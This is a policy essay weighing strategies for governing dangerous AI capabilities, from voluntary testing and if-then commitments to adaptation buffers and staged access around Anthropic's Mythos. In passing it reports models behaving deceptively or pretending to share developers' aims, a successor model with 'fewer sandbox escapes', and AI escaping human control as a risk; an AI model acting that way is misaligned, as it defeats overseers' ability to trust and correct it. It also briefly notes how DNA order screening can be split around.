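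Ball's example was open-weight AI. Suppose a law makes every developer guarantee that nobody can misuse its model. A company that publishes its weights cannot promise this, so it leaves the market, and a few closed companies remain with the money and the motive to defend the law. If widely available models would have kept those companies in check, the law has created a new danger. Ball admitted that open models might turn out to be terrible. He thought nobody yet knew enough about the technology or its economics to take big steps, though he accepted small ones.

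Waiting can also lock in bad conditions, because companies that grow powerful without rules will resist them later, as Collingridge would have predicted. Path dependency is a good argument for rules that expire or that officials can easily amend, but a weaker one for having no rules, unless bad laws are harder to reverse than bad market conditions.

Ball did not want to wait on everything, either. While in government, he worked on screening orders for synthetic DNA, although no AI-assisted attack had prompted it. He knew that attackers could evade the screening. If laboratories check every order longer than 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, an attacker can order pieces of 49 and join them together. Officials must then rely on surveillance to catch the outbreak. He preferred several imperfect safeguards like these to the intrusion into private life needed to stop every malicious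 developer.

### Ball's position after Mythos

Ball supported some rules well before Mythos. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, July 2025) proposed statutes covering large developers instead of particular models. That year Ball also backed SB 53, California's transparency law, because the new "reasoning models" had impressed him. He evidently asks for less evidence when a rule imposes a lighter burden.

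Ball's tone became more urgent after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*, a New York Times article written with a co-author from the other party, Ball (2026) described immediate risks to national security and complained that "Washington lacks urgency". The next day, he and the lawyer Kevin Frazier published *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), which suggested that developers voluntarily give new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, two or three weeks before release. If the center found a serious cyber threat, it would alert the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, which could use an existing fund to help defenders prepare. The plan was partly meant to avoid mandatory review, and Ball and Frazier told developers that a voluntary system was the most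 likely way to keep a mandatory one "off the table".

Kapoor and Narayanan also rated voluntary testing as one of the less extraordinary measures on their scale, and thought it could give defenders more time if done well.

President Trump signed an order in June setting up a voluntary programme, but its testing standards were classified. Ball argued that the programme amounted to compulsory licensing. He felt vindicated when the government withdrew public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. He still agreed with the administration that something had to be done. He proposed making the state transparency laws federal and having government-licensed private auditors check whether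 developers follow their own safety plans. The government could make certification by these auditors compulsory for the largest developers, or reward it with protection from some lawsuits.

Ball's support for review is mostly the evidence-led response he had promised. In 2024 he said that dangerous models might require a new policy regime, preferably a federal one, and in 2026 he proposed one. His new job does not explain the change, because he had published the plan for voluntary review before Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported the move in June, and had begun writing about private auditors long before that. He did have an interest by the time he criticised the limits on GPT-5.6, although he wrote in his own name. OpenAI has gone further than Ball by supporting mandatory national rules based on capabilities, as Lehane (2026) set out in *The AI policy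 window is open. We need to act*. Ball wrote in August that collective action should be "as narrow and modest as possible".

His view of how governments respond has changed more. In 2024 he cited their tendency to lash out as a reassurance, but by June 2026 he was complaining about one that had. He blamed officials and outside allies who had spent a year playing down the risks, and regretted not countering them more forcefully while he was in the White House. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported that in October he told a Harvard audience he expected much of frontier AI governance to be "built in a state of crisis".

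This is hard to reconcile with his earlier hope that waiting would lead to a carefully tailored law. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) think the real choice is between rules that people can debate now and "indiscriminate" ones that a panicked government imposes later. Someone who still favours waiting can reply that the officials of 2026 panicked because they were unprepared, and that they could have hired experts and agreed on tests years earlier without restricting any model.

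## The case for preparing now and acting on agreed triggers

The third position is to prepare now and restrict a model only if it crosses an agreed threshold. If the danger never appears, the public will have paid for salaries and paperwork but lost no useful technology.

An invented example shows what preparing now and acting on agreed triggers could be worth. Suppose a coming model has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage if nobody restricted it. Restricting the model would prevent the damage but cost its users $30 billion in lost benefits, whether or not it was dangerous. Preparing to test and restrict it would cost $1 billion.

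| Course | Calculation ($ billion) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 30 | $30 billion |
| Never restrict | 0.2 × 100 | $20 billion |
| Prepare, then restrict only a dangerous model | 1 + 0.2 × 30 | $7 billion |

The $13 billion gap between preparing and the next-best course is an option value, meaning the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The calculation assumes that tests are accurate, that the restriction arrives in time and that the government is willing to use it. A government that prepared nothing but improvised a perfect response would do slightly better, at $6 billion, so the case for preparing depends on improvisation being hard.

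### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their version of this strategy "radical optionality". They start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
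3. A dual-use technology this powerful will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments will need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

They do not defend the first assumption, but they support the third by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Detailed regulations would have been foolish before anyone was building a bomb, but hardly anyone now thinks private citizens should be free to buy one.

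The fourth assumption rules out improvising, because Winter and Bullock expect that an agency that starts hiring and setting up tests only when the danger is unmistakable will be too late for a proportionate response. They also doubt that institutions will notice in time, because people are bad at accepting exponential growth. For example, the International Energy Agency kept predicting for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

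The strategy involves a radical level of spending. Winter and Bullock argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted has an expected return of a thousand times its cost. For a $1 billion programme, success would have to be worth $20 trillion. An industrial revolution might involve sums of that size, but it is much less clear that a better testing agency would secure them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that people can use such reasoning to justify almost any precautionary spending. Language models drafted most of that RAND report, and researchers checked it. However, most of what Winter and Bullock propose is cheap enough not to need a thousandfold return.

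### What a government would build first

Much of the programme concerns information. Transparency rules make companies publish their safety plans so that academics and journalists can examine them. Reporting rules make companies give more sensitive details to an agency in confidence. Winter and Bullock want both, followed by audits that check whether a company's plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

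They also want to protect employees who report a danger when their company has broken no law. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose a catastrophic risk only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. An engineer in another department who notices a danger may not be protected. US railway workers already have a broader right to report hazardous conditions, and a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would give AI workers something similar.

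An agency that learns of a dangerous biological capability must be able to pass the details securely to health and defence officials. Winter and Bullock doubt that anyone could set up a channel for this during an emergency. Allies can also share test results, as the British and American institutes have done.

Their example of a definition that an agency should be able to update is the one in SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after California's legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have changed the figure fairly quickly, but legislators would have needed to pass a new bill. Earlier drafts had allowed a more flexible definition, and legislators probably added the fixed figure to reassure small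 companies that it would not apply to them.

For evaluation, Winter and Bullock propose writing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and increasing its funding, which is about a tenth of what its British counterpart receives. They also propose hiring more experts than current rules require and perhaps keeping a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. They would help companies protect their models from theft, because a government can no longer choose how to control a model once a foreign state has stolen it.

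The same reasoning counts against some deregulation. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to strip out a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium because it would have removed the states' options before Congress had agreed on any federal rule to replace them.

### One commitment and its parts

Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules but say little about how to write one. Holden Karnofsky works through an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place", with a promise to delay the model if necessary. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025, so he has a financial interest in a business that such rules would bind.

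The capability in his example is expert advice on weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The commitment applies if a model's advice would give this person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. A vaguer phrase, such as "meaningfully improved assistance", would let a developer decide afterwards what it had promised.

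A thorough test would be an uplift study of such people, using a harmless pathogen that is as hard to work with as a dangerous one. Most developers use cheaper tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous capability, but passing doesn't show that a model has it.

For models that pass the easy tests, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeded, nobody would have a practical way to show the model was harmless, so the developer should act as though it were dangerous.

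The commitment then requires the developer to reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice, which a team of testers checks by trying to get it themselves. The developer must also store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

The safeguards have to work before the model gains the capability, so the deadline depends on when that happens. If they aren't working by then, the developer must not release the model or even store it. Tests cannot identify that moment exactly, so Karnofsky suggests a buffer: the developer acts when tests show that the capability is near. If the tests give four months' warning and the safeguards take ten months to build, the developer must pause for six months. A wider buffer would shorten the pause but cause more false alarms.

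At first the company decides whether its model has reached the agreed trigger, perhaps with oversight from its board and outside auditors. Karnofsky expected that regulators would eventually have to enforce the commitments. Until then, he would allow a company to stop complying if a rival without similar commitments was close to building a more capable model.

Some risks don't suit triggers. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, Karnofsky thinks developers should adopt it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. For triggers, he also looks for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Fraud probably falls below these thresholds, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents. His candidates include hacking, mass persuasion, help with weapons and the automation of AI research.

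People who disagree about when the danger will come can still support a promise to adopt safeguards if an agreed trigger is met. Those who expect the danger next year expect the safeguards then too, while those who think it will never come expect the promise to cost no more than the tests. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that researchers calling for "evidence-based" policy had proposed much the same plan, which matches possible conditions to policy responses. But the two sides agree partly because they expect different things to happen, and their agreement may not last as the trigger gets closer.

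### Releasing a policy before it is finished

In older industries, the analysis usually comes before the product. American nuclear regulators quantify the risk of accidents that could damage a reactor core, and drug companies generally must run trials before selling a drug. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, doubts that AI companies can do the same for models that do not yet exist. He thinks mature methods could take decades to develop.

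Karnofsky's alternative is to treat a safety policy like software. A company publishes a rough version, tries it, finds its flaws and publishes a better one. He would like critics to ask how often a company revises its policy and whether it answers its own open questions, instead of complaining that the first version lacks rigour.

Governments cannot easily revise their rules, because every amendment starts another political fight. Karnofsky suggests that they require companies to publish risk policies with certain features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies. Governments could also create purely advisory institutes and extend their powers later if the institutes earn trust. Courts could handle particular cases under broad guidance from the legislature.

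Anthropic released its own policy early, publishing the first version in September 2023 and revising it at least four times by February 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That work required many busy departments to cooperate, and he doubts they would have done so without a formal commitment.

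The triggers worked less well. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it could not make a strong case that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. The burdens attached to the higher thresholds also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists this incentive among the justifications for the latest rewrite of the policy, in which Anthropic largely replaced its promise to pause on its own with public goals and regular risk reports.

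Critics on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that a company that can change a commitment at any time has not committed to anything. One said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected drastic revisions and that his plan had depended on voluntary policies leading to regulation. His 2024 papers support his point about regulation, since they contain the escape clause and predict that voluntary promises will not stop companies from racing towards large profits.

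The critics are still right to object to companies revising their own rules. A company that can fix a bad rule can also drop an expensive one, and outsiders will struggle to tell which it has done. If an agency revised the rules, companies would lobby the agency but could not change the rules themselves.

### Different triggers for security and jobs

Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy and labour-market policy should respond to different events. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody outside the company can use it. Security measures should therefore respond to demonstrated capability, so officials need access to models before release and the skill to test them.

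Help for displaced workers can wait for a different signal, such as job losses or falling wages, but preparation has to start earlier. A government may need years to find the money for better unemployment insurance, expand retraining and create benefits that workers can carry between jobs. Legislators might therefore have to begin before any security test had found anything. Sarma and colleagues admit that even with preparation, these measures could fail if AI automated a wide range of office work so suddenly that there were no comparable jobs to retrain for.

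Sarma and colleagues are also wary of automatic triggers. Models have passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They would use most indicators to prompt a reassessment. For instance, if AI systems could complete weeks-long software projects on their own, planners should revise any assumption that progress will be slow. Such a rule is easier to write than an if-then commitment because it does not have to specify the right response in advance, but it is also easier to ignore, since officials can reassess a danger and then do nothing.

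### Deferred costs and missing political will

AI companies have found much of this programme easy to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic both support a larger role for government testing, and a sceptic may suspect that they like the plan because its burdensome part comes later, if at all. Winter and Bullock reply that a ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want one should support reporting rules in the meantime. Bullock (2026) adds that companies have their own reason to want a capable government, because competent officials are more likely to target regulation well if the public suddenly demands it.

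This reply assumes that people can campaign for preparation and restriction at the same time. One of the LessWrong critics estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and money had gone into plans built on evaluations and commitments, at the expense of arguing for direct limits. Another participant thought this was overstated. Even if the share was smaller, the programme uses talent and money that could have gone to arguing for direct limits, and a government's budget would not show that loss.

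A government also might not use what it builds. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical rule from 2020 that would have paused AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done so or come close, and nobody has paused for that reason. Nobody had signed such a rule, but the lack of a pause still suggests how easily people get used to things that would once have alarmed them. Anthropic likewise found that governments did not act just because models approached its thresholds.

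In the same LessWrong discussion, a member of METR's staff gave the usual reply that political will may rise later, and good information should be ready if it does. The events of 2026 that Ball complained about support this, because the administration had the will to restrict Fable and GPT-5.6 before it could tell developers what standard they had to meet. In the invented example, preparing is worth its $1 billion cost even if the government will probably never use it. Each successful restriction saves $70 billion and the danger has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so the government would only have to act in more than one in fourteen of the cases where the danger appears.

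### Powers held in reserve

Preparation could also give a government powers that it misuses. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their programme. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which the government appears to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. They concede that the country might want the same powers in a real emergency. They prefer measures like safety testing, which help a government protect people without giving it much new power to threaten them.

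Their other protection, oversight by elected branches, has become less reassuring. A reader who replied to Bullock pointed to *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 that ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence. The president can now remove its members at will, which the reader thought would make it hard to build an expert staff. White House oversight is a poor check on an agency if the abuse is likely to come from the White House itself.

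Flexible definitions add to the problem, because an agency that decides which models a rule covers could use that power against a company the president dislikes. A legislature can limit this discretion by writing the trigger into the statute, but the trigger may then go out of date, as SB 1047's would have. Winter and Bullock accept some loss of control in return for flexibility, and would limit that loss by delegating only narrow powers.

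### When the safeguard takes longer than the warning

A trigger comes too late if the safeguard takes two years to build and the test gives only six months' warning. This is a serious problem for if-then commitments because Karnofsky reserves them for risks whose safeguards are hard to put in place.

He proposes starting preparations when a capability is forecast and imposing restrictions only when tests find it. A company that expects a dangerous capability in three years can hire security staff now, before any test has found anything. Legislators can also start early. In the invented timetable from earlier, they began a statute when a model first had the capability, and it was ready two years later, six months after the harm. A conditional law takes just as long, but legislators may agree to begin it in month 0, when there is only a forecast, because it will restrict nothing if the forecast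 is wrong. It is then ready in month 24, six months before the harm but two months after the capability has spread.

Starting early is not always enough. Anthropic expected to need protection against the most capable state hackers at its higher thresholds, but according to a RAND study it cites, such security is "currently not possible". The company's leaders thought their models might well cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without a pause or near-pause, possibly lasting years. He thought a unilateral pause would probably be counterproductive, because rivals would continue and the evidence of danger would be too ambiguous to persuade governments to stop them. If nobody can build a required safeguard in time, a commitment to have it is in practice a commitment to stop, and one company stopping alone does not prevent others from developing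 the capability.

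## The case for using the time before a capability spreads

The fourth position expects dangerous capabilities to spread even if one company pauses. It takes its vocabulary from Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner mostly accepts that AI's progress in coding and science could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that enough people would try, and that present defences could not reliably stop them. One success might kill thousands or even millions. But she thinks it is probably wrong to conclude, as many people do, that the only answer is to keep such models out of most hands, because permanent denial would not work and would greatly restrict freedom.

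### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly as chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. At this rate the cost halves about every seven months, and a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in six years. Two prices, one of them a seller's claim, aren't enough to establish a rate for today's models, but they show how fast the cost can fall.

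Toner therefore distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Knowing how close anyone is to human-level AI is a frontier target, and a government can pursue it by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters. Stopping a novice from getting help with smallpox is a fixed-capability target, which requires a government to control every system that can give that help. The number of such systems grows each year.

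Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed like this, but Toner says an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Controls on a given level of AI capability would therefore become both more invasive and less effective over time.

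### The adaptation buffer

Opponents of restriction often argue only that denial will fail. Toner criticises them for this because the danger would remain. She proposes using the time between a clear forecast that a capability is coming and the date when it is widely available, which she calls the adaptation buffer. A defence is ready in time if its lead time is no longer than the buffer. In the invented timetable from earlier, the buffer lasts 22 months.

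Defenders can lengthen the buffer by forecasting better, which moves F earlier, or by slowing the spread, which moves W later. Toner welcomes companies' uplift trials in biology partly because they improve forecasting. She also supports limited measures to slow the spread, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later.

An earlier forecast and slower spread both give people more time to prepare, but the months they add are not always equally useful. A hospital can replace its software in response to a forecast, but nobody can use a model to search for flaws until the model exists. In the timetable, the model exists for only ten of the 22 months, and an earlier forecast would not add to those ten. Slower spread would, but it also makes legitimate users wait, whereas a forecast requires only research.

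Toner's suggestions for using the time include teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face, building new AI abilities into common security software before attackers have them, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. In biology, she lists screening DNA orders, developing drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She offers these as a non-expert's sketch. Many of them involve no AI, which matters because some people think defenders need only keep a better model than attackers have. Toner expects that to work in some cases, but people still have to install the patches a model writes and get vaccines to the public.

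She also thought that one buffer had already begun. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and she thought this forecast was clear enough to justify starting work on defences.

Toner does not promise that the strategy will succeed. The buffer might be too short, or infrastructure companies might find it too hard to change their security. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she is pessimistic that society could adapt. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of dangerous tools reaching bad actors but no experience of machines more capable than their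 makers, and she is much less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### The case for lasting nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the rival strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want to keep catastrophic capabilities from malicious people by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards into AI services. Toner reads them as wanting to do this indefinitely.

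Hendrycks and his co-authors reason from chemical, biological and nuclear technology, where societies restrict access rather than simply adapt to open access. A laboratory that wants a dangerous pathogen must justify its request and get authorisation. Similarly, a virologist could use a model's full knowledge of pathogens after a company verified her identity. Such checks deter some people from attempting misuse and make it harder for banned users to return. They add government testing and liability rules because they expect each safeguard to have gaps.

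Identity checks work only while the model stays on a company's servers, so the strategy depends on securing the weights and controlling access to chips. Toner doubts that chip controls could stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement. She thinks they are better suited to limiting who can build the huge clusters that frontier models currently require.

The best argument for lasting controls is that some defences may take far longer to build than any buffer lasts. Suppose protection against engineered pathogens takes ten years to build and the capability spreads in two. Adaptation alone leaves eight years of exposure, and a leaky control that held the capability back for three of those years could save many lives. Toner could accept much of this, because she supports delay. She reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a year or two between a new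 capability and its open release, along with better protection against theft by China. She and supporters of lasting denial still disagree about what a government should do if the buffer ends before the defences are ready. Toner would keep building the defences and accept that attacks might do huge damage. Supporters of lasting denial would keep tightening the controls, and would have to defend the surveillance this requires as the capability gets cheaper.

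### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues make the advice to "build defences" more specific by tracing how AI causes harm: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and further damage follows. Controls on models act on the first two steps, while adaptation takes those steps as given and acts on the other three. The examples in this table come from their discussion of terrorist attacks on infrastructure and of spear phishing, in which a criminal sends tailored emails to get into a company's systems.

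| Aim | Spear phishing | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | Detect intrusions better; agree internationally on bringing attackers to justice |
| Defend against the initial harm | Train staff; let very few people open sensitive files | Use AI in defence; share information between organisations |
| Remedy the damage | Keep some false documents among the real ones | Build spare capacity; prepare rapid repairs and compensation |

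Arguments about timing usually give remedies too little attention. A power company's spare transformers and repair plan, like the resilience measures that Kapoor and Narayanan favour, are useful whatever tools an attacker used. The company can therefore start before anyone has forecast a particular capability, and its money isn't wasted if a forecast is wrong.

Adaptation also preserves uses that a restriction would block. But Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls, not replace them, and they don't expect it to happen by itself. Pedestrian deaths in Britain, for example, fell partly because people learned to be careful near cars, but also because of speed limits and safety campaigns.

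### Telling defenders before attackers

Defenders cannot use a buffer if they do not know it has begun. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system modelled on the way security researchers tell a software maker about a flaw privately, then publish it after the maker has had time to prepare a fix. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts and has three roles. Finders, who may work for the developer, a government institute or an outside testing group, discover that a model has a dangerous capability. A coordinator, preferably in government, receives their reports, sorts them by seriousness and passes the important ones to defenders. The defenders, such as a cybersecurity agency or a company that makes DNA to order, act on them.

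This works only if, while defenders prepare, malicious people either don't know that the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues want to keep both conditions true for as long as possible.

In 2024, several obstacles hindered efforts to govern AI capabilities before they spread. Companies feared that officials would leak trade secrets, and no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by AI systems. Ball and Frazier's voluntary testing plan would fill part of the gap for cyber capabilities.

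O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their system with a scenario that resembles the events of 2026. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, the cybersecurity agency confirms the result, and officials use the model to find flaws for operators to patch. A year later, a hostile state builds an equally capable model and attacks American infrastructure, but achieves very little. This outcome assumes that the hostile state needs a year to catch up and that operators fix the major flaws in that time.

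### How long the gap lasts

Recent estimates of the gap are mostly under a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by about four months since January 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cyber tasks. Anthropic expected a somewhat longer gap for Mythos. In April, according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*, Anthropic's Logan Graham wanted people to prepare for similar capabilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months". By June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a narrower range of six to twelve months for many other companies to have comparable models.

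A leak or theft can end a buffer much sooner. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama appeared online one week after Meta had offered it to researchers on request. O'Brien and colleagues also warn of an untrustworthy employee with too much access. Mythos Preview's first outside users reached it through Anthropic's servers or those of large cloud companies, so they could misuse the model but had no copy of its weights.

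The dates for Mythos Preview show how little time these figures leave. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. By convention, people who find a software flaw wait 90 days before publishing the details. If a patch appears sooner, they publish about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If someone found a flaw on 7 April and the software's maker released a patch just before the 90 days ran out, the details would stay private for about 135 days.

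| Event | Date | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 0 |
| Anthropic offers access to about 150 more organisations | 2 June | 56 |
| Anthropic releases a model of the same class to the public | Early June | About 60 |
| A four-month lag would end | 7 August | 122 |
| Users' time to install that late patch ends | 20 August | 135 |
| A seven-month lag would end | 7 November | 214 |
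| Anthropic's June estimate for many other companies | 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027 | 239 to 421 |

With a four-month lag, an equally capable open-weight model would arrive about two weeks before the end of the period users had to install that patch. The shortfall would be greater for most of the flaws, because defenders found them well after the first day. With a seven-month lag, users would have nearly three months to spare on that patch. An average lag may not hold for a particular capability, though. For example, an open-weight model can match a closed one on most tasks and still be worse at hacking.

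The public release in June did not by itself end the buffer. According to SecurityBrief UK, the public version of Mythos had guardrails and was not the variant for finding vulnerabilities. "Available" can therefore mean that anyone can talk to a model, that anyone can use its dangerous ability, or that anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Defenders mostly need to be ready for the last two. New buffers also open before old ones close. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a successor on 10 November and described it as better at finding vulnerabilities.

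### A bank, an attacker and a head start

A developer can deliberately create a head start through staged access, giving a model to vetted defenders first and to everyone else later. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a range of such policies for cybersecurity, from promoting defenders' access, to managing it, to denying access by default.

How long the head start should last depends partly on what defenders do with it. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Policymakers choose how long the bank has the AI model to itself and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for.

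A simple calculation, much cruder than Gans's model, shows why the window helps. Suppose the software has ten flaws and an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding each. The chance of a break-in is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the bank has time to remove six flaws first, the chance falls to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). Removing more than half of the flaws cuts the chance only by about half, because the attacker needs to find just one of the remaining four.

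Liability also gives the bank a reason to use its time. Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it, even when there is a window. A bank with more at stake repairs faster, but the attacker, expecting the flaws to disappear, hurries to find one first, which cancels part of the benefit. Suppose that full liability makes the bank spend an extra $5 million on repairs, which would cut the expected harm by $8 million if the attacker did nothing differently. If the attacker's haste shrinks that reduction to $3 million, the extra repairs leave society $2 million worse off.

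A longer window weakens this effect because the bank makes more of its repairs before the attacker gets access. Gans finds that a longer window calls for liability at least as high as a shorter one does, and that full liability is best when the window is long enough and the bank starts with few exposed flaws. But a longer window also delays access for everyone else, and the more valuable the model is to them, the stronger the case for a shorter window and weaker liability. Depending on these tradeoffs, the best policy may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it at once. If AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes the best choice in more cases, though the best window is not necessarily longer.

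Gans assumes that the bank repairs every flaw it finds. This reasonably fits a company that maintains its own code and has engineers to spare, but the organisations that used Mythos Preview also searched a lot of other people's code.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview and set up Project Glasswing to give defenders access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven other launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

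The first group contained few organisations from power, water or healthcare, and the expansion in June was partly meant to correct this. The programme's members, about 200 in all, were still a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic thought would probably need such tools. GARP (2026) reported that, according to a vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, banks of all sizes were concerned about access.

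The partners quickly found more flaws than usual. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that they had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

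The record is much fuller for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The counts for 22 May, shortly before the first public release of a Mythos-class model, come from the company's dashboard as quoted in Openwall (2026) and Anthropic's update. The November counts come from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which also includes flaws found by the company's other models.

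| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers had patched about one reported flaw in sixteen before the wider release. They had patched a larger share of the more serious flaws, 75 of the 530 reported, or 14%. False alarms explain little of the gap between finding and fixing. By May, human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the candidates that the model rated high or critical. They found that 91% were real, although they agreed with the severity rating for only 62%.

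Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most of the 90-day periods had not ended, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded, with some asking the company to send reports more slowly. The first reason no longer applied by November. At least 967 of the 1,596 reports made by 22 May, or 61%, still had no known patch more than five months later, even assuming that all 629 patches were for flaws in those reports. Some of the 967 were probably false alarms or flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, but that is unlikely to explain them all.

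Reporting was also slow. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers after the firms' review. Some of the others were already known, and Anthropic said many more were waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them. It sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without that review, which saved Anthropic time but could give maintainers more false alarms to sort through.

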